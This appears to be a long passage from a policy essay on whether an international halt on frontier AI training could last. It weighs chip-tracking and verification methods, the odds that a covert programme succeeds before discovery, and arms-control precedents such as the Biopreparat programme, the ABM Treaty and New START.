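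Stolen weights are more useful to a rival than a stolen bomb design. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a design but not plutonium, and it spent most of those four years building reactors and plants to make it. Whoever steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it, so four years is far too long an estimate for containing existing models. It may be too short an estimate for how long a rival would need to train something new, which takes chips in large numbers. China made advanced chips a national priority in 2015, before the American export controls, and still can't make enough of them.

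### Does unused knowledge decay?

Know-how can also be lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a halt in weapons design could make much of the relevant knowledge disappear. They interviewed American bomb designers and concluded that documents and computer programs hold only part of what designers know. The rest is judgement, such as a sense of which simplifications in a calculation are safe. Designers acquire it by working with experienced colleagues and seeing whether their predictions hold up in tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense", and a country that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

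The British programme supports them to some extent. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, yet it needed almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, about twice as long as the Manhattan Project. Britain was also much poorer than the United States, which may explain some of the difference. Clearer evidence comes from the 2000s, when the American nuclear weapons agency found it could no longer make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that it needed to refurbish an old warhead. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The agency eventually restarted production, after years of delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

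If a halt stopped all large training runs, some knowledge of AI would fade in the same way. Companies would break up the teams that keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and their members would forget details that nobody wrote down. Knowledge of methods that help only at large scale would fade most, because nobody could practise them on small clusters. Chipmaking probably depends even more on this kind of experience, but factories would preserve much of it by making chips for phones and cars.

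But AI developers can store far more of their work than bomb designers could. The code that trained a model still exists, often with records of every experiment. The weights are a complete working product, and a copy kept for 20 years would behave exactly as it did at first, provided there was a machine to run it. An old model can also answer questions about how to build another, whereas a reader can misunderstand an old paper about bomb design. OpenAI's agents already succeed at most of the tasks they get in monitoring training runs, work for which people rely on experience. Models are less reliable at judgement. In a small test in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and they fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. However, models are improving quickly.

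Practice wouldn't stop either. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies only if designers have nothing to design, but under most proposed halts, thousands of organisations would still run, adapt and train smaller models, and universities would still teach the subject. A new group would have to relearn how to work at large scale, but it could start with people who knew everything else. For the knowledge to decay as MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, governments would have to ban most machine learning and destroy the stored models, and they could never be sure they had found every copy.

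A researcher who is 30 when a halt begins can still remember the work at 50, so the loss of know-how would offer little protection before the halt's second or third decade. Followers could reach the leader's present level long before that, within months or a few years.

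## Could a secret programme succeed before it is found?

A covert programme would start with much of what it needs, since open models, published methods and experienced researchers are already spread around the world, but it would be short of chips. Its success would depend on how fast it could build a dangerous system with the chips it had hidden, and on how soon somebody found it. A larger programme would work faster but leave more traces.

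### How inspectors look for hidden chips

Chip records are the best place to start looking for a secret programme, because so few companies make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses public data from Epoch AI to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and link 15.7 million of them to their owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. A government with access to sales and customs files should do better than researchers using public sources. But ownership records don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites.

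Records are also less reliable when buyers lie. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that a Singaporean cloud company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Few inspectors enforced the export controls in place at the time. A halt with inspectors in every chip factory should lose track of far fewer chips, but it would still have to deal with those that went missing before it began.

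Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites use the same kind of air conditioning as hospitals and supermarkets. Satellite images also can't show what the chips inside are doing.

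Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power steadily day and night, which is unusual, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Between 335 and 1,325 known data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. Electricity records also become less useful over time, because the work chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Half a million H100s would draw about 650 megawatts, but if that trend continued, chips made six years later could do the same work with about 40 megawatts.

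Inspectors can find out what a building contains if they know which one to visit and the government lets them in, but working out what its chips have been used for is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, security features inside chips and separate devices that could record the chips' activity. They expect a determined cheat to get around both until engineers have done much more work on them. Both also monitor only sites that inspectors already know about.

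Informants can reveal a site that leaves no visible trace. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage the methods closest to being ready, because governments have used them for decades. They say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be, since whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the staff lie. A programme spread over many small sites is harder to see from above, but it involves more people and more chances of an accident. If it had 50 sites, each with an independent 2% chance of being discovered per year, investigators would have a 64% chance of finding at least one within a year.

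Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators using all these methods could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try, they think investigators couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

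MIRI's draft treaty forbids unmonitored clusters of more than sixteen H100s, a limit about 600 times smaller than the smallest sites that satellites can reliably find. The treaty therefore depends on tracking new chips from the factory and finding existing ones before they disperse. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine set absolute limits equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Those limits are much easier to enforce, but a would-be violator could do far more while staying under them.

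To find a secret programme, a leader that imposed a halt on an unwilling rival would have to rely mostly on satellites, spies and its own companies' sales records. Reconnaissance flights would require access to the rival's airspace, and getting electricity records would require help from the rival's power companies.

### How many chips could a government hide?

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimates of a covert programme's chances. Scott Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the team expects the United States and China to locate 98.5% of existing chips. In one branch of the project's scenario, China cheats and its covert programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the time.

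These figures look inconsistent, since 1.5% of 200 million is three million. The smaller number is what China hides in one story, and the larger one is closer to an upper limit. The project estimates that in the year before a deal, China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or about 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for detection. In one passage, Alexander also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone. If China had a tenth of the world's stock, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000, which is fairly close to the number in the story.

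The million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten can't account for are a larger share, about 5%, of a much smaller total.

| Estimate | Total stock | Share missing or hidden | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, from public data | 20.2 million chips | about 5% | about 1 million |
| Plan A, chips not located | 200 million H100-equivalents | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Plan A, range for Chinese diversion | 200 million H100-equivalents | 0.1–1.4% | 0.2–2.8 million |
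| Plan A, story of a covert programme | 200 million H100-equivalents | 0.25% | 500,000 |

If 5% of the stock were still missing when the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, the missing chips would amount to ten million H100-equivalents, twenty times as many as in the story. Most missing chips presumably belong to small companies that nobody has bothered to trace, and no single government controls them all. Still, Plan A's estimate assumes that investigators with official access will account for many more chips than the public record does, and nobody has yet tried such an investigation.

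One of Plan A's authors gave such a programme around a 10% chance of reaching top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040. This assumes that the programme exists, so the chance that China both starts one and succeeds is lower. The 10% estimate is also much lower than the near-even odds the project gives for the deal breaking down by 2040.

The team doesn't treat the 10% as firm. Its members disagreed about covert programmes while writing and still describe their uncertainty as substantial. In the scenario, they are very confident by 2040 that no such programme exists, largely because of lie detectors and new ways to monitor computers without exposing private data. Without that technology, the team still thinks investigators would very likely find a programme of this size, but is less sure. One author gives such lie detectors about a two-thirds chance of existing if AI pauses at the level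 of top human experts.

### Could one year of work take ten?

The 10% estimate depends on a covert programme being very slow, which some readers find hard to believe. Plan A predicts that, without a deal, the leading companies would build superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the deal would have begun. A participant in the project's online discussion pointed out that the covert programme seemed to need until about 2043 to reach top-expert-dominating AI, and asked why it would take more than ten years to do one year of work. Under Plan A, the covert programme could also read everyone else's research.

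The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the programme would have very little. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, 200 times as many as the programme had hidden. But comparing the programme with the whole industry exaggerates the difference, because several companies would be duplicating each other's work. The project estimates that a single leading laboratory would have about 30 times as much compute as the programme.

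The project also estimates that a tenfold cut in experimental compute slows research only about 2.5-fold. At that rate, a 30-fold cut slows research about fourfold and a 200-fold cut about eightfold, so one year of work would take four to eight years. If progress were proportional to compute, a 30-fold cut alone would turn one year into thirty. Reduced compute therefore explains only part of the delay, and something else has to account for the rest.

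In a race, the leaders would keep buying chips throughout the year, whereas a covert programme would have only the chips it had hidden. It would also have fewer researchers and couldn't advertise for more. At the end, it would need a very large training run. Half a million H100-equivalents running for a year at 40% of peak speed perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. If a dangerous system needs more than that, the programme has to wait for better methods. The table shows how many years it would have to wait before a one-year run was enough, first if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and then if algorithms improve at half that speed.

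| Compute needed when the halt begins (FLOP) | Threefold a year | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10^29 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 10^30 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 10^31 | 6.7 | 13.4 |

A delay of ten years is therefore believable if the final step takes around 10^30 FLOP and algorithms improve slowly. That much compute isn't absurd in a scenario where companies have 100 million H100-equivalents for research. But if a dangerous system took only 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure used above for a violator with sixteen H100s, this programme could train one in about a month. The dispute over the ten years is mostly about how much compute a dangerous system needs, and the project's reply doesn't resolve that.

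One of Plan A's authors would worry much more about covert programmes if the deal began after AI had taken over the coding in AI research, because hidden chips could then run AI researchers. Plan A assumes the deal starts about a year before that point, but the same author would prefer an earlier start.

The programme would also lose chips over time. A participant in the discussion believed that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and the programme couldn't easily replace them. If half failed every five years, 500,000 chips would fall to 125,000 in ten years. This would set the programme back, but at the slower rate in the table, better methods would make up for the fourfold loss in two and a half years. Another participant thought the world's hidden stock would also shrink as new officials took over, employees talked and owners sold their chips to buy-back schemes.

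A full shutdown would slow the covert programme by stopping most of the outside research it could copy. It would also make success more valuable, because everyone else's AI would stop improving. One author imagined a programme that has 100,000 hidden chips, makes AI methods 10 to 100 times more efficient by 2040, and is then only a few years from automating AI research. The author didn't think the outcome was obvious.

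### What a yearly chance of discovery implies

If investigators have the same chance p of finding a programme each year, the chance that it is still secret after t years is (1 − p)^t. About 11% of programmes would stay hidden for ten years if the yearly chance of discovery were 20%, and about 60% would if it were 5%.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
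|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 4% |

The table shows why the argument about ten years matters. With good detection, at 20% a year, a programme that needs only three years has about an even chance of finishing in secret. A programme that needs ten years has a better than even chance if detection is weak, at 5% a year.

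The formula also shows roughly what the AI Futures Project's estimate implies. Suppose an undisturbed programme would have an even chance of reaching its goal by 2040. For its chance of getting there undetected to be 10%, its chance of staying hidden for the whole decade would have to be about 20%. Investigators would then need about a 15% chance of finding it each year, which is a demanding standard to keep up for ten years. The 10% applies to a single programme. If two governments each ran one with the same independent odds, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19%.

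Ten years without a discovery is weak evidence of compliance if investigators were unlikely to find a secret programme. Suppose a government initially believes there is a 30% chance that its rival has one. If investigators had a 20% chance of finding it each year, ten years without a discovery should lower that estimate to about 4%. If their yearly chance was only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 20%, and the government might still feel pressure to start its own programme.

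Real discovery rates would change over time. Moving chips and constructing facilities in the first year probably creates more evidence than running them afterwards, although the number of former employees who might talk keeps growing.

No formula can determine how much risk governments should accept. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, compares limits on AI with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much undetected cheating or foreign snooping it would accept, not on seismology. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

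### How often have inspectors caught cheats?

The record of nuclear arms control is encouraging but limited. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures. These include the START inspections, the worldwide sensor network for detecting nuclear tests, and the most thorough version of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. However, these systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record wouldn't include a violation that nobody noticed.

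Earlier, weaker inspection systems missed major violations. Iraq, for instance, worked on a nuclear weapon in secret during the 1980s while International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. An AI halt would probably begin with a system more like those early ones, because much of the technology for monitoring chips doesn't exist yet. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is fairly optimistic that governments could improve a halt's prospects by investing in verification before they need it.

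The worst precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was one of the three official sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet government then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly did civilian research on vaccines and medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

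The convention provided no inspectors. American intelligence suspected several Soviet sites in the 1970s, but satellite pictures couldn't show what people were making inside them. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised the matter the next year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Convincing evidence of the programme's size came only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect.

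If investigators had had a 20% chance of proving the violation each year, the programme would have had about a 4% chance of lasting as long as it did. With a 5% yearly chance, its odds would have been nearly even. A single case can't establish a rate, and this one became famous partly because it lasted so long, but it shows that a huge secret programme need not come to light within a few years.

An AI programme should be easier to find in some ways than a biological weapons programme. AI chips come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, whereas many companies sell equipment for growing dangerous bacteria, and it is much the same as the equipment for making vaccines. Inspectors with a right to visit suspicious sites would also have made Soviet cheating much harder.

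The case is more discouraging about informants. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, many knowing only their own part, and it took more than fourteen years for a senior insider to defect. The rewards for whistleblowers that Scher favours should work best in countries whose citizens can leave and talk to foreigners. In a police state, scientists thinking of defecting also have to consider what will happen to their families.

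Western intelligence services did better with Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant in September 2009, before Iran had started enriching uranium there. Their agencies had already watched it for some time. They had an advantage because Iran had been under intense suspicion since 2002, when an opposition group exposed an earlier secret plant at Natanz. A government hunting for covert AI programmes might watch one main rival just as closely, but it would struggle to do the same for every country with a few thousand chips.

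### After discovery

Fordow was discovered before it was finished, but Iran kept building and was enriching uranium there by early 2012. A 2015 deal halted enrichment at the site, but Iran resumed it in 2019, after the United States had left the deal. American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025, more than fifteen years after its existence was announced.

The Soviet case went little better. Britain and the United States privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about Pasechnik's revelations because they didn't want to endanger his reforms or other arms-control talks. Soviet officials let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 but continued to deny that the programme was offensive. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it was offensive and promised to end it, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to Western inspectors.

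A slow response is worse with AI because the programme may be close to finishing when somebody finds it. If a programme needs eight years, investigators find it after six and governments argue for two, it will finish before they act. The programme's managers might also work faster after the discovery because they would no longer need to hide it.

Governments would argue partly about the evidence. A spy's report may convince the government that receives it, but publishing the report could expose the spy. The accused government can say that the chips were running weather forecasts, as Soviet officials blamed the anthrax on meat. Governments may act too late if they wait for proof, but acting on suspicion will sometimes lead them to attack a data centre that was complying with the halt. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would be enough to deter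 cheating.

Governments may also choose not to act when enforcement would hurt their own interests. Chinese companies have used subsidiaries in other countries to get around American chip controls. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, reports that guidance from the US Commerce Department lets companies that bought restricted chips without a licence keep running them until further notice, and doesn't mention any new enforcement measures. The department already knew about the gap in its rules when it allowed this, but it wasn't enforcing a halt and might take a secret superintelligence project much more seriously.

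One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion expected much firmer action after a complete shutdown. This person thought it more than 70% likely that spies would discover a covert programme, and very likely that other countries would then bomb it, because governments willing to destroy their own chipmaking machines would also be willing to attack a cheat. Those governments might also have more time to act, since a smart system in a hidden building would need factories, robots and more chips before it could win a war, and such construction would be easy to notice in a world that had given them up. The participant conceded that this wouldn't help if the system could build decisive weapons in a basement.

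Governments that feared AI would be readier to bomb a data centre in a small country than one in China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage carries less risk of war but might only delay a programme. Sanctions take effect slowly, and the accused country may already have all the chips it needs. A leader that imposed a halt on others would have to choose among these measures each time it found a violation, and if it backed down once, rivals would have less reason to fear it the next time.

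The consequences of discovery therefore also affect how many programmes begin. In the earlier calculation, a programme with a 10% chance of success had about an 80% chance of being caught within ten years. A country may think a 10% chance of a decisive military advantage is worth the risk if getting caught means losing some chips and enduring a few months of bad publicity, but the same odds look much worse if it means years of severe sanctions or the destruction of the country's whole AI industry.

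Even forceful action works best early. Inspectors who find a programme before it has trained anything can seize the chips and end it. Once the programme has a dangerous model, they also have to find every copy of the weights, and a stored copy needs no power station or cooling plant.

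## Would the leader's successors keep the halt?

If a government catches a covert programme in the twentieth year of a halt, it must still care enough about the halt to act, but most of the people who began the halt will have left office by then. In the 30 years to December 2026, the White House changed parties five times and China replaced its top leader twice. Companies offer even less continuity. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has existed for half the length of a 30-year halt.

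Suppose a joint halt has to survive seven changes of leadership, and each new leadership has an independent 10% chance of ending it. The halt then has a 48% chance of surviving all seven. Its chance of surviving rises to 70% if each new leadership is 5% likely to end it, and falls to 21% if each is 20% likely to. For the halt to have a 90% chance of surviving, each new leadership could be no more than 1.5% likely to end it. Sitting leaders also change their minds. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in less than two and a half years, under the chief executive who had introduced it.

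If one country imposes the halt, only that country's later leaders can call it off. Judging by the American record, the halt would then have to survive five changes of leadership instead of seven. But those later leaders would have made no promise to a foreign partner, and a rival's new leaders might be more willing to resist than the ones who gave in.

### Why a new government might end it

New leaders may think the danger is smaller than their predecessors did. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could hope to start a nuclear war and survive the reply. HCSS's *Hard Times For Arms Control* (2022) notes that the treaty had no end date and that many people saw it as the cornerstone of nuclear arms control. George W. Bush thought it was outdated because it kept the United States from defending itself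 against countries such as North Korea, and he withdrew in 2002 without accusing Russia of breaking it. A successful halt on AI is open to the same rethinking, because each new government experiences its drawbacks without seeing the disaster it may have prevented.

Domestic opponents may campaign on ending a policy. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Trump's administration later moved partway back towards regulation, but not steadily. It ordered the suspension of access to two of Anthropic's models, but in May 2026 Trump dropped a planned order that would have given the government up to 90 days with new models before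 their release, as TRT World's *Trump drops AI oversight order after Silicon Valley pushback* reports.

The nuclear deal with Iran had the same weakness. Barack Obama's administration made it a political agreement so that the Senate wouldn't have to ratify it, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators, including every Republican, voted to move ahead with a resolution against the deal, two short of the number they needed. Trump campaigned against the deal and left it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Biden wanted to restore it, but his negotiators failed, and by then Iran had gone well beyond the deal's limits. A hostile government could do even more damage to an AI halt, because if it spent one four-year term building what the halt had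 forbidden, the next government would have nothing left to restore.

Domestic opponents of arms limits may resort to violence and may eventually prevail, as they did in Japan between the wars. In 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted new limits on the Japanese navy over the objections of its general staff. An ultranationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. Officers who opposed the limits gradually took over the navy's leadership, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

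Memories also fade. Thirty years into a halt, roughly half of American adults would have been children or not yet born when it began. Politicians can lose interest much sooner. Congress passed strict banking rules in 2010, after the financial crisis, and relaxed them for many mid-sized banks in 2018. If an AI accident frightened governments into a halt, people who wanted to resume development would probably argue within a few years that engineers had fixed the cause.

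### When the same leaders end it

A crisis between the enforcing powers can end a moratorium without any change of leader. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. Dwight Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but he didn't, and neither did John F. Kennedy when he took over in January 1961. Nikita Khrushchev, who had led the Soviet Union throughout, broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have prepared many of them while the moratorium was in force.

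A change of leader saved New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, for a few years. According to Harvard's Belfer Center (2026), the treaty took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one five-year extension. Trump's first administration took no action on the extension. Biden became president 16 days before the treaty would have expired, and he and Vladimir Putin agreed to the full five years. Talks on a replacement stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and refused inspections.

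Around that time Ed Ifft, an American arms-control specialist, worried that the two sides would "fritter away" the remaining three years and face another crisis in early 2026, possibly with a new administration in Washington. They did, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the treaty's expiry as the end of an outdated model in which only two countries limited their weapons, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026). The war did most of the damage to the treaty, but an American president who valued it more might have accepted Putin's offer to keep its central limits.

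A crisis over Taiwan would more directly threaten a halt led by the United States and China. It would set the two enforcing powers against each other over the island that makes most of the chips they had agreed to control.

New leaders can also make crises more likely. Binghamton University describes research on a "turnover trap", in which rivals test a new leader and both sides bluster, as Trump and Kim Jong Un did in 2017. During an AI halt, a rival might test a new president by turning inspectors away from one data centre. The president, with little experience, would have to decide whether this was a provocation or the start of a secret programme.

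### What research on new leaders has found

Political scientists have mostly studied alliances, which are easier to count than arms-control treaties. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. When a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the old one, non-democracies were more likely to end alliances early, but democracies were not.

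For a halt led by the United States and China, this suggests that an American election may be less dangerous than it looks, and that a change of leader in China would be rarer but riskier. But alliances are a favourable case for democracies, because the main parties often agree on them. They didn't agree on the Iran deal or on Biden's executive order, and a halt that cost American companies trillions of dollars would probably become a partisan issue too.

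Other results are mixed. Bryan Rooney and a colleague found that new leaders change how their countries vote in the UN General Assembly across a wide range of international conditions, according to Old Dominion University. But researchers who expected new leaders to order fewer weapons from their country's existing suppliers found no such effect. A new leader can change a UN vote much more easily than an air force that flies American planes can switch to Russian ones. A halt might therefore be safest once people have built agencies, companies and careers around it.

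A halt set by treaty would be weakest between signature and ratification. Bohmelt (2019) argues in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover* that a new leader with different supporters is less likely to ratify a treaty that the previous leader favoured. Delays in ratification are common. The Alva Myrdal Centre counts 33 states that have signed but not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons.

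### How long agreements last

The largest relevant study, Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, covers all 7,966 international agreements that the US government listed as in force between 1982 and 2012. It compares treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, with executive agreements, which don't. About 20% of the agreements ended during the period, after an average of 7.3 years. A typical treaty had a 15% chance of ending within the period, and a typical executive agreement had a 50% chance. If the risk was constant over 30 years, the chance of ending was about 0.5% a year for the treaty and 2.3% a year for the executive agreement.

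Either rate would be good news for a halt, since 2.3% a year gives an even chance of lasting three decades. But the sample consists largely of routine agreements, on matters such as taxes, extradition and stolen vehicles, which nobody gains much by breaking. The difference between the two forms is more useful evidence. It remained after Nyarko allowed for subject, partner country and president, and was slightly larger when the president had little support in the Senate, which made a treaty harder to pass. Nyarko's explanation is that presidents show real commitment by taking the trouble to pass a treaty. If so, forcing a doubtful promise through the Senate might not make it last any longer.

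Senate votes on four nuclear agreements fit this explanation. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, by 93 to 5. Both lasted about 30 years. New START passed by 71 to 26 and worked for 12 years before Russia suspended it. The Iran deal, which most senators opposed, lasted a little over two years.

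The table adds two more cases. It counts the time until a party left, suspended or broke the restraint, or until it expired.

| Restraint | Years in operation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | 2.8 | Khrushchev resumed testing |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | 30 | Bush withdrew |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | 31 | Trump withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START, 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired on schedule, and New START replaced it |
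| New START, 2011–23 | 12 | Putin suspended it |
| Iran deal, 2016–18 | 2.3 | Trump withdrew |

If we count START's expiry as a success, these restraints broke down five times in about 93 years of operation. That is a hazard rate of 5.4% a year, which would give a halt a 58% chance of lasting ten years and a 20% chance of lasting 30. The four treaties that the Senate approved broke down three times in 88 years, or 3.4% a year. At that rate, a halt would have a 71% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting 30. Both rates are somewhat lower than the 7% implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A.

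New presidents ended three of the five restraints that broke down, but six cases are too few to establish a rate, and a different choice of cases would change it. In 2014, Barack Obama accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty but kept the United States in it, so both the violation and the change of president mattered in that case.

The breakdowns were also connected. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) describes how the United States and Russia ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms-control treaties over 20 years as tensions rose. When relations between two powers worsen, several agreements tend to fail together. An AI halt would probably last or collapse along with the trade and military agreements its partners had at the time.

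How long a treaty lasts isn't always a good measure of how long countries obey it. Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), found that arms-control agreements lasted longest when at least one nuclear-armed state belonged to them. Agreements also tended to last longer if they had bodies for settling disputes, or if they had no verification at all. Budlong suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification. A simpler explanation is that a treaty without inspectors rarely produces the public proof of cheating that would end it. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, stayed in force throughout the Soviet programme that violated it.

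Governments that abandon a verified halt may not be able to agree on another. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar et al., 2026) covers 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40% of which had no oversight. Countries made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues think such agreements need mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. If a president abandoned an AI halt in a calm year, those conditions might not return for a long time.

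### When scientists have stopped

Scientific moratoria have usually been short, and most ended because scientists or officials had agreed on rules for resuming. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists worldwide to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous bacteria. Biologists seem to have complied. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The moratorium had lasted seven months, so its founders' successors never had to decide whether to keep it.

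The US pause on funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, stayed in place when Trump succeeded Obama as president. Obama's administration had imposed it in October 2014 on some experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS. Trump's administration lifted it in December 2017 and introduced a review process that Obama's officials had outlined shortly before they left office, so it mostly carried out the previous administration's plan. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether such research had caused the Covid pandemic, Trump ordered a new suspension. The first pause restricted only work that the US government paid for, so private and foreign laboratories could have continued without violating it.

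The restraint on editing human embryos to make babies has lasted longer. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. That month Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for such work. The ban was part of an annual spending law, so Congress had to renew it each year, and did so under presidents of both parties. When a House subcommittee dropped the ban in 2019, the full committee restored it within two weeks.

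In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a third edited child was born later. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and most countries kept or tightened their rules. The restraint on editing embryos survived his violation because the three children gave neither him nor China power over anyone else. An AI halt might not survive even one violation if the violator built superintelligence.

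### Restraints that have lasted

Some restraints have lasted for decades. The Antarctic Treaty has kept military bases off the continent since 1961. *AI and Arms Control* reports that the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked remarkably well so far. The United States licensed no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012. No law forbade them, but regulation, high costs and public opposition discouraged utilities from building them.

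American nuclear testing may be the most relevant case. The United States carried out its last nuclear explosion in September 1992, and Congress passed a law restricting further tests. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all tests, but presidents of both parties still went more than 30 years without resuming them. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered new tests, but his energy secretary said they would involve no nuclear explosions.

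In each of these cases, a country had little to gain by breaking the restraint. The United States had already tested more than a thousand nuclear bombs and could study its weapons with computers. Armies can disable soldiers without blinding them with lasers, and few governments badly want a military base in Antarctica. *AI and Arms Control* contrasts the laser ban with failed attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, both of which promised large advantages in war. Advanced AI offers both military power and enormous profits, so the failed attempts look like the closer precedents.

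AI differs from all these weapons in one way that helps a halt. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI will be much more dangerous to the country that owns it than nuclear weapons are, because a country can control its bombs far better than anyone can control advanced AI. A leader who believes this has a selfish reason to keep the halt. But a successor who thought engineers had learned to control advanced AI would have more to gain from breaking the halt than any country had from breaking these earlier restraints.

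### What the war games add

The AI Futures Project has also run a number of war games, in which people play the governments involved, to see how a halt might unfold. In an online discussion comparing Plan A with a full shutdown, a member of the team wrote that this kind of regime "often breaks down" in the games. This was the member's main reason for wanting to use the time quickly instead of waiting 30 years. The member added that governments could make such a regime harder to leave, and strongly favoured doing so.

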